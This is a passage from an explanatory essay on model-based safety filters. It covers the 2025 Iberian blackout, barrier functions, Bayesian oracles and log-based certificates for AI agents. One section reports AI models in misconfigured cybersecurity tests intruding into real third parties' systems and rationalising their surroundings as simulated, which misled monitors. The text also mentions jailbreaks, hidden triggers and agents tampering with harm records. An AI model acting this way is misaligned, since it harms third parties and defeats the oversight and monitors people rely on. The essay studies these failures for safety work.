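Finally, it may be impossible to write down the failure set. Data about how a plant behaves cannot determine what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that an AI system should never take an action that may plausibly harm a human. A computer would need formal definitions of harm and causation to check this rule, and Dalrymple and colleagues can cite only theoretical proposals for them. People can label examples to train a classifier, but its errors must then also be bounded.

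These problems affect the four domains below to very different degrees.

| Cause | Power grid | Living body | Market | Open-world software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing variables | Protection settings that differ from the rules | Undiscovered biological pathways | Unmapped links between firms | A connection nobody knows is open |
| Harms too rare for the data | A new kind of blackout | Side effects in one patient in many thousands | Crashes | New combinations of harmless steps |
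| Hidden state | Output of rooftop solar panels | Disease without symptoms | Other traders' debts | The contents of other people's servers |
| Delayed effects | Side effects of a fix, minutes later | Damage after months or years | Losses when loans fall due | Code that runs weeks later |
| Reactions | Relays that disconnect power plants | Patients who stop a treatment | Traders who anticipate the filter | Outside programs that respond automatically |
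| Unwritten failure set | Mostly written, as voltage and frequency limits | Partly written, varies by patient | Disputed, since a price fall may be justified | Mostly unwritten |

### The Iberian blackout

The grid is the easiest of the four, since its physics is well understood and most of its limits are numbers. Even so, on 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within about a minute and a half. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls the collapse the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The official investigation, by a 49-member ENTSO-E panel, found many interacting causes rather than a single one (*Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026).

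The cascade involved reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering net energy. Absorbing reactive power lowers the local voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a "fixed power factor", meaning they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that a plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs 0.203 units of reactive power for each unit of output, so when large plants reduced their output by about 500 MW between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, they absorbed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) less. This pushed the voltage up.

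At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of overvoltage. This cut off 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, and losing that absorption raised the voltage further. Plants near Badajoz with 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and another 928 MW across five provinces disconnected almost immediately afterward. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

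All of this is consistent with the equations that engineers use for grids, but the problem was with the data those equations would have needed. Just before the Granada trip, the high-voltage side of the transformer was at 417.9 kV, under the 420 kV limit in most of Europe and well under Spain's 435 kV. Albustami and Taha explain that overvoltage relays usually measure the voltage inside a plant or on the far side of a transformer, which operators' control systems generally do not monitor. Operators could therefore see an acceptable voltage on their screens while a relay was about to act.

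The settings of those relays were also uncertain. ENTSO-E found that many diverged from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. According to Power Magazine, some plants disconnected at voltages they were supposed to tolerate, and some did so without the delay needed to ride out a brief spike. A filter whose model took these settings from the rulebook would have predicted that the plants would stay connected. Even under the rules, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so some could disconnect when the voltage reached the top of the operators' permitted range.

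Small solar installations added hidden state, because operators could neither see nor control most systems under 1 MW. As the voltage rose, net demand on the local grids increased by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop systems were shutting off automatically. According to Modern Power Systems, the panel still lacked some of the Spanish data when it wrote its first report, which was published five months after the blackout.

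The operators' own actions had delayed side effects. In the half hour before the collapse, they damped two oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This also raised the voltage, though it was still within the operating range. The frequency filter from the earlier worked example would have approved these actions, because none of them creates a power deficit. While the voltage was low during the oscillations, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. They had to reconnect the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use.

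The fallback, automatic defence plans that disconnect customers, did not help either. The plans worked as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for falling frequency. Disconnecting customers can make an overvoltage worse, as EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes. EPRI is an American research institute, and two utilities with power plants in Spain, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. It also describes repeated breaches of voltage limits and frequent overvoltage disconnections before the day of the blackout. So although a blackout of this kind was new, the data already contained warnings of its main elements.

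Better data could fix much of this. Albustami and Taha developed a method that predicts the voltage at each relay after a possible event, such as the loss of a plant, and works out which relays would trip next. They tested it on four standard grid models and on a simulated 2,000-node grid that reproduces the mechanism of the blackout. It flagged every event that caused a further trip within the relays' reaction time, and no plant it classified as safe tripped within that time. Where relay data is missing, the method uses bounds or lists the plant's safety as undetermined. These were simulations, so a real operator would first have to collect the relay settings, or at least trustworthy bounds on them, from many private plants. For now, a grid model can reliably predict frequency after the loss of one station and still be unreliable for voltage a few hundred metres behind a plant's fence.

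### Test environments that were connected to the internet

Developers of software agents rarely have equations like those that describe a grid. They often rely instead on an assumption about what the agent can reach, for example that no action in an isolated test environment affects anything outside it.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which this assumption was false. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and in each incident a model gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), states that neither Anthropic nor the partner that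 built the environments had known about the open connection. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in that account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

A filter built on the same assumption would have had no grounds to intervene, because its model would contain no path to outside systems and therefore no way to harm them. A shield computed from that model would permit every action, and its safety proof would be valid but rest on a false premise. More records of the models' behaviour would not have corrected the premise unless someone searched them for outside connections. A direct check of the network would have corrected it, and Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have helped.

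In July, Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised this view in September, after restarting the models partway through the transcripts and altering the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real, and had treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. When researchers strengthened the evidence that the environment was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue the task.

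Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. Nobody had told it which systems were in scope. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A better model of consequences would not have been enough in this case, because the failure set was unclear.

A model's false belief can also mislead its monitors. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents afterwards, its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers in its coding product would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on the decision maker's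 description of the environment is much less useful as an independent check.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build the missing models. Dalrymple and colleagues call their framework "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model, ideally as a proof that others can check.

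Because one model may be wrong, the framework allows a set of them. One form of the guarantee is then

P_M(the system violates the specification) ≤ ε, for every model M in the set,

where P_M is the probability according to model M and ε is the risk that society has agreed to accept. The bound holds in reality if at least one model in the set describes reality correctly, or overestimates the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. This is the same demand as in a classical filter, extended from a car or an aircraft to anything an AI system might affect.

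Dalrymple and colleagues base their case for this ambitious programme on the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A developer could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and testers would have no practical way to find it. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently in use. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

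The arithmetic on rare harms shows that testing has real weaknesses. The bridge figures are weaker support, because they show how much a good theory helps once engineers have one. Engineers can test steel in a laboratory, and steel does not change its behaviour in response to the bridge's design. The dispute is over whether a comparable theory is possible for bodies, societies and the internet.

### Can anyone model a body or a society?

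Critics of the framework point out that a proof concerns symbols. Engineers formally verified the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance, for example, but their proof covered errors in the program, not the descent itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Defenders accept this and reply that their guarantees are always relative to a model. Taken alone, the critics' objection would also count equally against the F-16's collision-avoidance system, which has saved pilots. The dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can bound the model's errors.

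The critics think nobody can build a trustworthy model of consequences for biology. They argue that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, researchers would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The starting data would be just as hard to obtain, since a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

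Defenders answer that a guarantee does not require an exact prediction. A model that correctly predicts a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be enough, even if it doesn't predict the exact temperature. For the virus, they propose comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone, so there is no need to simulate a human body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which defenders accept for the sake of caution.

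This is a good answer to the demand for a full simulation because it replaces an impossible calculation with a large but finite one. But it does not show that the test errs only on the side of caution. HIV usually needs two different proteins on a cell's surface to enter the cell, so a check that considered one pair of proteins at a time could clear it. Genetic material can also do harm without infection, such as by direct insertion into a cell's DNA. Each gap can be closed once someone thinks of it, as with any missing variable. The check also depends on predictions of how proteins interact, and biological predictions often fail. Even defenders say the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

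This kind of caution causes problems sooner on the open internet. Suppose an agent sends a series of ordinary queries to a remote database server and triggers an undiscovered bug. To rule this out, the verifier would need the code of every server the agent might contact. It could instead assume that any message to an unknown server may have any effect. That assumption is safe, but the verifier would then have to block all contact with unknown servers, like the "agnostic" model that approves nothing. For a grid, engineers can look for a bound between these extremes by measuring inertia or collecting relay settings, but nobody has shown how to find one for the internet as a whole.

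The two sides also disagree about how strong a guarantee has to be. Critics argue that a DNA synthesis machine with a 1% chance of producing something dangerous would give little protection against an attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders reply that a guarantee can be valuable without being absolute, and that the framework allows different levels of rigour. Both replies are correct, but an attacker can search for a request that works and repeat it, so the bound would have to hold for the worst possible request rather than for an average over typical ones.

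Defenders have two further safeguards for when the model is wrong. The first is to verify the system only for a short period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes again. This shortens the predictions but does not help with delayed effects, since an action can look harmless for an hour and do damage a year later. The second is to compare observations with the model at run time and switch to a backup when they diverge. Defenders cite a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation had no proven error bound, but a monitor could detect if it stopped matching the real bat. This works well when the first error only loses a point, but in the Iberian blackout, the lines to France opened 24 seconds after the first large trip, and the available backup addressed a different problem.

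Critics also ask how anyone could confirm that a deployed machine matches the one in the proof. Defenders suggest cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, which could show that an operator is running the verified software. These measures would not have exposed the error in Anthropic's tests, where the mismatch was in the network around the agent.

Defenders favour the approach for domains with solid science and without chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. They do not recommend it for chatbots or for outcomes that depend on what particular individuals do. This removes much of the disagreement, since they largely concede the critics' point about open-ended agents, though valuable guarantees may still be possible elsewhere. The blackout suggests that even the favoured domains will need a great deal of work on measurements and settings before a proof is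 much use in predicting how the real plant will behave.

### ARIA's move to cybersecurity

The largest open question is how much AI can speed up the modelling. Critics expect AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models of biology or society. Defenders expect AI assistants to draft models that human experts then check. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on this since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme.

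Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The programme was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", which would check its outputs before they took effect. (The backup filter called gatekeeper is a separate invention.) Early work focused on using software to control physical systems such as energy networks.

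The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) is an interview with David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time and first author of the 2024 framework. He had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow. He cancelled the selection of that team because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. The programme would instead broaden its modelling and proof tools to cover software, hardware and multi-agent systems. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now often communicate over the internet.

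Dalrymple gave two reasons for choosing these applications. He expected AI to change society sooner than he had previously thought, and work in information technology produces results faster. He also wanted tools to help people oversee AI systems as the systems carried out longer research projects on their own.

Ammann, who succeeded him as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. It moves £18 million from machine learning to the tools and makes cybersecurity the initial focus. She writes that the need is urgent, because AI is getting better at attacking computer systems, and that the chance of progress is unusually good. A programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, had already shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. The proofs took too much labour to extend to large systems, but AI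 may reduce that labour. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

Neither document describes the move as a failure of world models. ARIA says its conviction in the programme's vision is unchanged, and Ammann still plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The choice of domain fits the critics' view of where proofs are easiest, because code, unlike a patient, is already a formal object. But that link is an inference. ARIA's stated reasons are speed, urgency and politics.

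The new plan has more modest goals for the sciences. In epidemiology, ecology and macroeconomics, Ammann expects that researchers may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct. A consistent model can still be wrong about what an action will do, so a filter used on a patient or a market could not base a guarantee on consistency alone.

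## Filters that allow for errors in the model

A filter does not need the exact model if it plans for the worst case in a range of models that includes the correct one, as the grid filter did when it used the lowest plausible inertia. The wider the range, the more restrictive the filter must be. If the filter assumes an inertia of 4 seconds but the true value is 2, the 6% deficit it permits at 49.9 Hz takes the frequency down to 49.15 Hz. A filter that assumes 2 seconds permits a deficit of only 3.2%, half the limit under the 4-second assumption, but is safe for any inertia of 2 seconds or more.

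In this example, the largest permitted deficit is 1.6% per second of inertia that the operators can count on. Much of the research on such filters is therefore about how to justify a narrower range.

### Planning for the worst disturbance

Engineers often don't know which number in the model is wrong. They can then lump all the errors into a disturbance w that acts on the plant and has a known maximum size W:

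x′ = f(x) + g(x)u + w, where ‖w‖ ≤ W.

The worst disturbance pushes the plant straight toward danger, which lowers the rate of change of the barrier function h by ‖∇h(x)‖W. The filter subtracts this amount in advance:

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) − ‖∇h(x)‖W ≥ −αh(x).

If every state in the safe region has an available input that satisfies this condition, h is a robust control barrier function. Such a function certifies that a controller can keep the plant in the region despite any disturbance within the bound (*Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, 2026).

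A filter that allows for a hidden deficit of up to 1% prevents the failure in the earlier example, where a small station tripped unnoticed and the hidden 1% deficit lowered the frequency to 49.44 Hz. The condition becomes 6.25·ΔP + 0.0625 ≤ h, which reduces the permitted deficit at 49.9 Hz from 6.4% to 5.4% and keeps the frequency from crossing 49.5 Hz. Below about 49.56 Hz, the condition requires a surplus, which rises to 1% at the limit. A charged battery can supply this surplus, but if nothing on the grid can, no action satisfies the condition. The equipment therefore has to be strong enough to overcome the worst disturbance in the range. If the hidden deficit is 2%, the frequency still settles at 49.44 Hz.

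*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a test in which researchers sent a four-legged robot along a course three metres long and one metre wide, over a sideways-sloping ramp covered in slippery plates. With an ordinary barrier filter, which assumed no disturbance, the robot consistently slid out of the safe region, just as it did with no filter. This shows that a modest slope can make a filter fail if the filter's model leaves it out. A filter that allowed for random disturbances kept the robot inside in four runs out of five. Five runs are too few to show how safe this filter is, because one failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

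*Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) notes that planning for the worst case may require more cautious inputs than a design that has the true model. One remedy is to estimate the disturbance while the plant runs. The filter in *Robust Safety Critical Control Under Multiple State and Input Constraints* (2025) compensates for the estimated disturbance and keeps a margin only for the estimation error, which shrinks exponentially with time. This suits a steady disturbance, such as a constant slope. But if a second station trips a minute after the first, the estimate is suddenly wrong and most of the margin is already gone.

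### Learning the error from data

A single bound W also ignores the fact that engineers know some states much better than others. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that fits an unknown function to measurements and gives, for each state x, a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The standard deviation is small near states where someone has taken measurements and grows with distance from them. Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, use one to learn the part of the dynamics that their equations leave out. In simplified notation, their filter requires

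∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u + μ(x)) − |∇h(x)| · βσ(x) ≥ −αh(x),

where βσ(x) is the half-width of a band that should contain the true error. With no data, μ is zero and σ is typically the same everywhere, which brings back the worst-case condition. As data accumulates, the band narrows and the filter permits more. Gutierrez and Hoagg keep the number of stored measurements fixed, adding new ones and discarding old ones, so the calculation does not slow down as the plant runs.

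The band depends on an assumption about how smoothly the error varies. Suppose grid operators have measured the model's error accurately once, when solar panels supplied 20% of the power, and want to know it at other solar shares. A common form of Gaussian process has a length scale, which sets how quickly the error can change. With a length scale of 20 percentage points, the band at a 25% solar share is about a quarter as wide as it would be with no data. At 60%, it is 99% as wide, so the measurement is nearly useless there. If the operators instead assume a length scale of 100 points, the band at 60% is only 38% as wide as it would be with no data. The filter then permits more only because the assumption changed, since the data is the same.

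The factor β needs an assumption too. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use

β = b + s√(2(γ + 1 + ln(n/δ))).

Here s is the size of the measurement noise, γ is the most information that the measurements so far could contain, n is the number of state variables and δ is the accepted chance that the band fails. The term b is an upper limit on the function's norm in a "reproducing kernel Hilbert space". This norm grows as the function becomes larger or more irregular. The band is valid only if b is at least as large as the true norm.

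This is a serious weakness. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) studies the same kind of band in a method for tuning controllers by trial and error. It argues that engineers currently have no way to derive b from what they know about a plant. In the paper's numerical experiments, an invalid b led to significant safety violations. The paper also found that earlier implementations of the best-known algorithm for the task had replaced β with a constant, usually 2, which forfeits the guarantee. Setting b too high, however, makes the method overly conservative, as *PACSBO* (2024) points out.

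Fiedler and colleagues propose relying instead on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply the function can change, together with a limit on the noise. Engineers can sometimes get such a constant from physics or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that the constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and proposes deliberately overestimating the norm from data. With either approach, a larger bound is safer but makes the filter more conservative. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), where a neural network learns the error while the controller runs, the filter stayed safe for assumed constants from 0.1 to 0.4 but became more conservative as the constant grew. Some systems have no useful limit on steepness. For example, when a relay disconnects a power plant at a certain voltage, the grid's response jumps, and a smooth model fitted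 to measurements taken just below that voltage understates the uncertainty just above it.

A wide band can also leave the filter with no action that passes the worst-case test, most likely at the start, when it has little data. Capone and colleagues' filter then explores by trying the action that would be safest if the model's errors were as favourable as the band allows, measuring the result and updating the model. They prove that, with high probability, the filter will find an action that passes the test again before the plant leaves the safe set, provided that the filter updates the model often enough and that a safe action exists everywhere with some margin.

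In one simulation, a car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front. The filter started with no model of the car and only ten measurements to set up its Gaussian process. At first it often found no action it could permit, but after about six seconds it had learned enough to stop exploring, and the car kept a safe distance throughout the 100-second run. With a simulated quadrotor, learning took about two seconds. Both simulations updated the model every hundred-thousandth of a second. In sets of 100 runs at various update rates, the method sometimes failed when updates were slow, though less often than random exploration. It therefore suits fast machines with harmless intermediate states, but a doctor who waits weeks for the result of a treatment cannot use it.

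Other designs avoid exploration by assuming a good fallback. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies model predictive shielding to a learned model. The risks at each step add up, so a 1% limit over 10,000 steps allows a risk of one in a million per step. The paper reports no violations in simulated control tasks. But it assumes that engineers already have the fallback and a region in which it keeps the plant safe under every disturbance, and for an unfamiliar plant these may be the hardest things to get.

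### The most alarming plausible theory

A band around one model works less well when there are rival accounts of how the plant works, such as one in which the loss of a station sets off a second loss. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a filter that uses many theories. Each theory gives probabilities for every observation and for harm from every proposed action. The filter starts with a prior weight for each theory and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so theories that predicted the observations well gain weight. It blocks an action if any theory that is still plausible puts the probability of harm above a threshold.

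Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote can overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate can never be lower than that member's.

To decide which theories are plausible, the filter ranks them by weight. A theory stays in the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. Suppose the grid's dispatcher proposes to disconnect a station and the filter has three theories:

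| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The inertia is 4 seconds | 70% | 0.1% |
| The inertia is 2 seconds | 25% | 2% |
| Losing one station trips another | 5% | 40% |

The weighted average is about 2.6%. With α = 0.1, the third theory is excluded and the filter's estimate is 2%. With α = 0.04, it is included and the estimate is 40%. If the threshold is 5%, whether the station goes offline depends on α.

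The guarantee is as follows. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) among the plausible theories.

The proof uses 1/w, where w is the weight of the true theory. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies 1/w by the probability that the weighted mixture of all theories gave to the observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to it. When this ratio is averaged under the true theory, the denominator cancels and leaves a sum of the mixture's probabilities, which is at most 1. So 1/w does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that 1/w ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is then at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight therefore never falls below δ times its prior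 weight, which is enough to keep the theory in the plausible set. The highest estimate in the set is then at least as high as the true theory's.

This holds even if observations depend on each other and on the agent's changing behaviour. It also doesn't require a written definition of harm, although the filter needs some source of data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

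They tested the idea in a simulated game with ten options. Each option had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features added to the reward. An agent chose up to 25 times and learned from the rewards, but any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. Each of the 1,024 possible lists served as a theory with equal prior weight. A 95% guarantee therefore requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

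Over 10,000 games, the filter with a very low α rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a filter that used the weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a filter with a high α usually underestimated that chance. The theorem held up, but in this game getting its protection meant rejecting nearly every action, and the settings that allowed useful work had no clear advantage over averaging.

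The threshold also matters. Even a filter that had the true theory allowed many explosions when the threshold was 10%, because a 10% risk on each of 25 actions leads to an explosion in 93% of games.

### Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor

When a filter rejects every action, something else has to act. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give that role to a mentor, either a human or a known safe program. They build the caution into the agent instead of adding a filter. The agent collects its world models, starting with the most probable, until they cover a share β of its belief, say 95%. It then chooses the course of action with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It hands the decision to the mentor if every option has a worst-case value of zero, and does so with some probability if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

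Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event E, such as a blackout, one of the agent's models matches the real world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, this model predicts every observation as well as the true model does, so its weight stays at a constant fraction c of the true model's weight. If β is high enough, this model always stays in the set the agent considers. The worst-case value of causing E is then zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

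Nobody has to describe E in advance or recognise it when it happens, provided that checking for it is not too hard computationally for the agent's class of models. This is an advantage where the failure set is hard to write down, and Bengio and colleagues' filter lacks it because each of its theories has to give a probability of harm. But the required pessimism can be extreme. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the true model's prior weight. If w is 0.1% and c is 1%, keeping this bound to 1% requires β = 0.9999999. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise w before the agent takes over, which lowers the required β.

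Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it asking for help falls to zero. They give no limit on how long this takes, and the agent would need far too much computation unless the set of models were very simple. The protection also covers only unprecedented events, so if the mentor causes a disaster once, the protection no longer stops the agent from causing it again.

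### When the truth is not among the models

All these guarantees require that the truth lies within the range, the band or the list of theories. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen when it doesn't. Suppose a coin is fair, but the filter has only two theories, one in which heads come up 90% of the time and one in which they come up 10% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After three more heads than tails, the odds are 729 to 1. If tails cause harm and the filter has dropped the second theory, it puts the risk at 10% when the true figure is 50%. More data does not help, because the odds never stop swinging from one extreme to the other.

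A longer list of models is more likely to include the true one. Cohen and Hutter point out that the set of all world models a computer could simulate is so large that assuming it contains the true model carries little risk. But such a set also contains a model that predicts harm from almost any new action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple models may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still count harmless actions as harmful, and they list limiting this overcaution as an open problem. Mathematics alone cannot show that a given plant has a range of models wide enough to include the true one and narrow enough to permit harmless actions. Operators can measure the grid's inertia, but nobody has found such a range for the open internet.

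Some researchers argue against planning for the worst case. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for a car on a road with unknown friction. The filter estimates the friction as the car drives and calculates the probability of staying safe over a coming period, averaged over the current estimate. It then limits how fast this probability may fall, much as a barrier function limits the approach to danger. This gives the car more freedom than planning for ice on every road. However, the guarantee concerns a probability calculated from the filter's friction estimate. If the filter assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate, the calculated probability can be high while the car is sliding. An average can also hide a severe but unlikely possibility, as in the grid example with 2.6% and 40%.

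A realistic version of Bengio and colleagues' filter would have too many theories to process exactly, so the researchers suggest training a neural network to estimate each theory's weight. They warn that the network would make mistakes of its own and that the agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Checking that the model still fits

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI also propose run-time monitoring, which is a more practical reply. Ma and colleagues propose that a system check whether its observations are recent, whether its model applies to the current conditions and whether the fallback would work. If the evidence is insufficient, the system should gather more, wait or abandon the action.

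Suppose operators believe that the grid's inertia is between 3 and 5 seconds, and a small station providing 1% of rated power trips. The frequency should then fall at 0.05 to 0.083 Hz per second. If it falls at 0.125 Hz per second, the model is wrong, and the filter can switch to stricter limits before anyone proposes a larger disconnection. The cause could be an inertia of 2 seconds, or an inertia of 4 seconds with a second, unnoticed loss of 1%, and the reading alone can't distinguish between them.

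Such checks are much weaker for rare harms. Suppose an action causes harm once in 1,000 uses, but the filter's preferred theory predicts once in 10,000. On average, it takes about 2,100 uses for the evidence to favour the correct rate by 20 to 1. By then, about two uses will have caused harm, and those harms are the monitor's main evidence that the action is dangerous.

Cohen and Hutter's proof shows that monitoring cannot help with an event that has never happened, because two models that differ only after the event keep the same relative weight until it occurs, however many observations come before. For example, a relay might disconnect a power plant at 436 kV on a grid that has never gone above 435. A model that includes the relay and one that omits it would fit the records equally well, so even a perfect match would not show which is right, and someone would have to inspect the relay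 to find out.

Faulty records cause a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the system records harm. No observation can distinguish the two while the records are accurate. If the recording fails or the agent tampers with it, the data will favour the second theory, and a filter that relies on the data will stop detecting the harm. They suggest keeping both theories in the plausible set and treating tampering as a harm in itself, so that the filter can block the first attempt, though this protection lasts only until the recording first fails.

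The filter also gets no data on the results of actions it blocks, so a theory that wrongly predicts harm from them may never be ruled out. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could correct this by demonstrating harmless behaviour, but a person would then have to judge the blocked actions without the filter's help.

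## Certificates computed from logs of past actions

Developers of software agents rarely have a list of rival theories about the agent's surroundings, but they usually have logs. When an agent built on a language model calls a tool, such as a command that deletes a file, the surrounding software can record the call and its result. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) build a shield from such logs and calculate a certificate, an upper limit on the probability that an agent behind the shield does something irreversible during a task.

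### From a transcript to a confidence set

An agent's transcript contains every prompt, tool call and reply so far and can grow without limit, so engineers first replace it with a few true-or-false facts, such as "the agent has permission to write" or "the agent is in a protected directory". Each combination of values is one state, so four facts give 16 states. They also list the types of tool call, including HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. For each state and call type, they list the states that could follow.

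The logs supply the probabilities. If agents made a certain call in a certain state 4,000 times and it misfired 480 times, the estimated misfire rate is 12%. Earlier results influence which calls an agent makes next, so the number of samples for each pair of state and call depends partly on the outcomes being counted. Standard error formulas assume no such dependence. Baheri and Wei therefore choose a number of samples n₀ for each pair before anyone examines the logs, and use exactly the first n₀ results.

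They then surround each estimate with a confidence set. It contains every distribution over the listed outcomes whose distance from the estimate, added up over all outcomes, is at most

β = √( (2/n₀) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) ).

Here k is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of state-action pairs and δ is the accepted probability that at least one of the sets excludes the true probabilities. With two outcomes, 96 pairs, 4,000 samples and δ = 5%, the logarithm is ln(2 × 96/0.05) = ln 3,840 ≈ 8.25, and β is about 0.064. With only two outcomes, one probability rises by as much as the other falls, so each can be off by up to half of β, or 3.2 percentage points. The true misfire rate lies between 8.8% and 15.2%. Halving this margin requires four times as many samples.

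If a pair has fewer than n₀ samples, its confidence set contains every distribution over the listed outcomes. This applies equally to a call that no agent has ever made in that state and to one with 3,999 samples. If harm is a listed outcome, one of these distributions gives it a probability of 100%, and the certificate must cover that case. The filter can therefore block a dangerous call even if the logs contain no accidents.

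### Why the bound holds for any model

Let Vₖ(s) be the highest plausible probability of harm within k further calls from state s. It is 1 if the harm has already happened and 0 if the agent has halted. In every other state, V₀(s) = 0 and

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted calls a, max over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where C(s, a) is the confidence set. This is the recursion that probabilistic shields use, with a second maximum over the probabilities that the logs cannot rule out. To find that maximum, a computer moves up to β/2 of probability from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous ones.

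Suppose a call could do harm but did none in 4,000 logged uses. Its highest plausible risk is still 3.2% per use, so an agent that may make the call ten times has a certified risk of 1 − 0.968¹⁰, or about 28%.

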